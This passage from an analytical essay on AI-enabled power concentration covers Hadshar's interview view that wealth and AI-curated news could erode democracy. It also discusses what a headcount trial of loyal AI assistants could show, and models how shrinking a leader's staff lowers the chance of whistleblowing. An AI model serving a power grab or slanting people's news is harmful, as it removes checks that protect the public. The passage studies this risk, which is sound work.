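Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, but where a few wealthy people influence the choice of candidates, foreign policy and what the public believes. According to Qureshi, the interviewer, Hadshar thinks such gradual changes could be just as dangerous as deliberate seizures of power. Hadshar and Davidson agree on the factors involved, but Hadshar puts more weight on wealth and on damage to public understanding.

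The economic argument is that workers have influence because they can strike and because governments need their taxes, and that they would lose both sources of influence if AI did all valuable work. Hadshar compares this with states that rely on oil revenue. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway, which is a healthy democracy, and about 70% in the Gulf states, which are not. Norway may have remained democratic because it already had strong institutions, or because most of its revenue still came from other sources.

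Most of this argument has as its main premise that people's labour loses its value, which doesn't happen with a weaker assistant. Such an assistant could still widen inequality. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. If a company with a 1% share raised its output by half once, its share would rise to about 1.5%. If it instead grew 10% faster than the rest of the economy every year for 20 years, its share would reach 6.4%. A single gain from a weak assistant is therefore much less worrying than a lasting advantage, such as permanently better access or the ability to turn profits into more AI labour.

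The argument about public understanding depends less on AI being highly capable. Hadshar expects people to rely increasingly on AI to choose and summarise their news, which would let whoever controls the AI slant that news. The powerful would also have more data and computing power to analyse events for themselves. Hadshar thinks such effects could matter more if AI progresses slowly, because they take time to build up.

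Qureshi objected that most people still get their news from established sources and many distrust AI. Hadshar replied that the volume of information may leave journalists and courts with little choice but to use AI, but conceded that AI could also make facts easier to check and that everything might turn out well. The case is mostly conjecture, but it describes the route to concentrated power that a weak assistant would do least to block. Confusion would also weaken the other checks. If it halved the chance that the public believed a true report, the 63% chance of exposure in the earlier example would fall to 32%, the same drop as cutting the staff from 100 to 38 would cause.

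### What a headcount figure could inform

A trial that compares an operator and a loyal assistant with unaided teams would provide direct evidence about some of these claims and no evidence about others.

| Claim | Would the trial inform it? |
|---|---|
| One person can do without most desk staff | Yes, for work like the tasks tested |
| Small groups gain more from AI than large ones | Yes, if larger teams also get assistants |
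| Loyalists with AI can replace experts | Yes, if operators differ in skill |
| An assistant's refusals limit its operator | Partly, for the models tested |
| Staff would report wrongdoing | No |
| Soldiers and judges would accept a seizure of power | No |
| AI damages public understanding | No |

Studies also need to test larger teams with assistants. If one person with AI matches four people without it, but four people with AI match 16, then one person is no stronger relative to four than before. The same amount of work would still involve fewer potential witnesses.

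When the trial's result is applied to the reporting example, uncertainty about each person's chance of reporting matters more than uncertainty about the headcount equivalent. Suppose 60 of a leader's 100 staff do desk work and 40 do work that needs people. With a headcount equivalent of four, 15 people with assistants can replace the 60, which leaves a staff of 55. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting, the probability of at least one report falls from 63% to 42%. The invented trial in the previous section put the headcount equivalent between 2.3 and 6.7, which would put that probability anywhere from 48% to 39%. But if each person's chance of reporting were 0.5% or 2%, the probability with 55 staff would be 24% or 67%.

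The reporting rate therefore deserves at least as much study as the assistant's ability. A headcount trial can't measure it, because its participants have nothing to report. Researchers could estimate it from past scandals by counting how many people knew and how many reported what they knew. If 200 people knew about a fraud and two reported it, the rate was 1%. But investigators mostly learn about frauds that somebody exposed, so a study of known scandals would overestimate the rate. Random audits of organisations would reduce this bias by also finding wrongdoing that nobody had reported.
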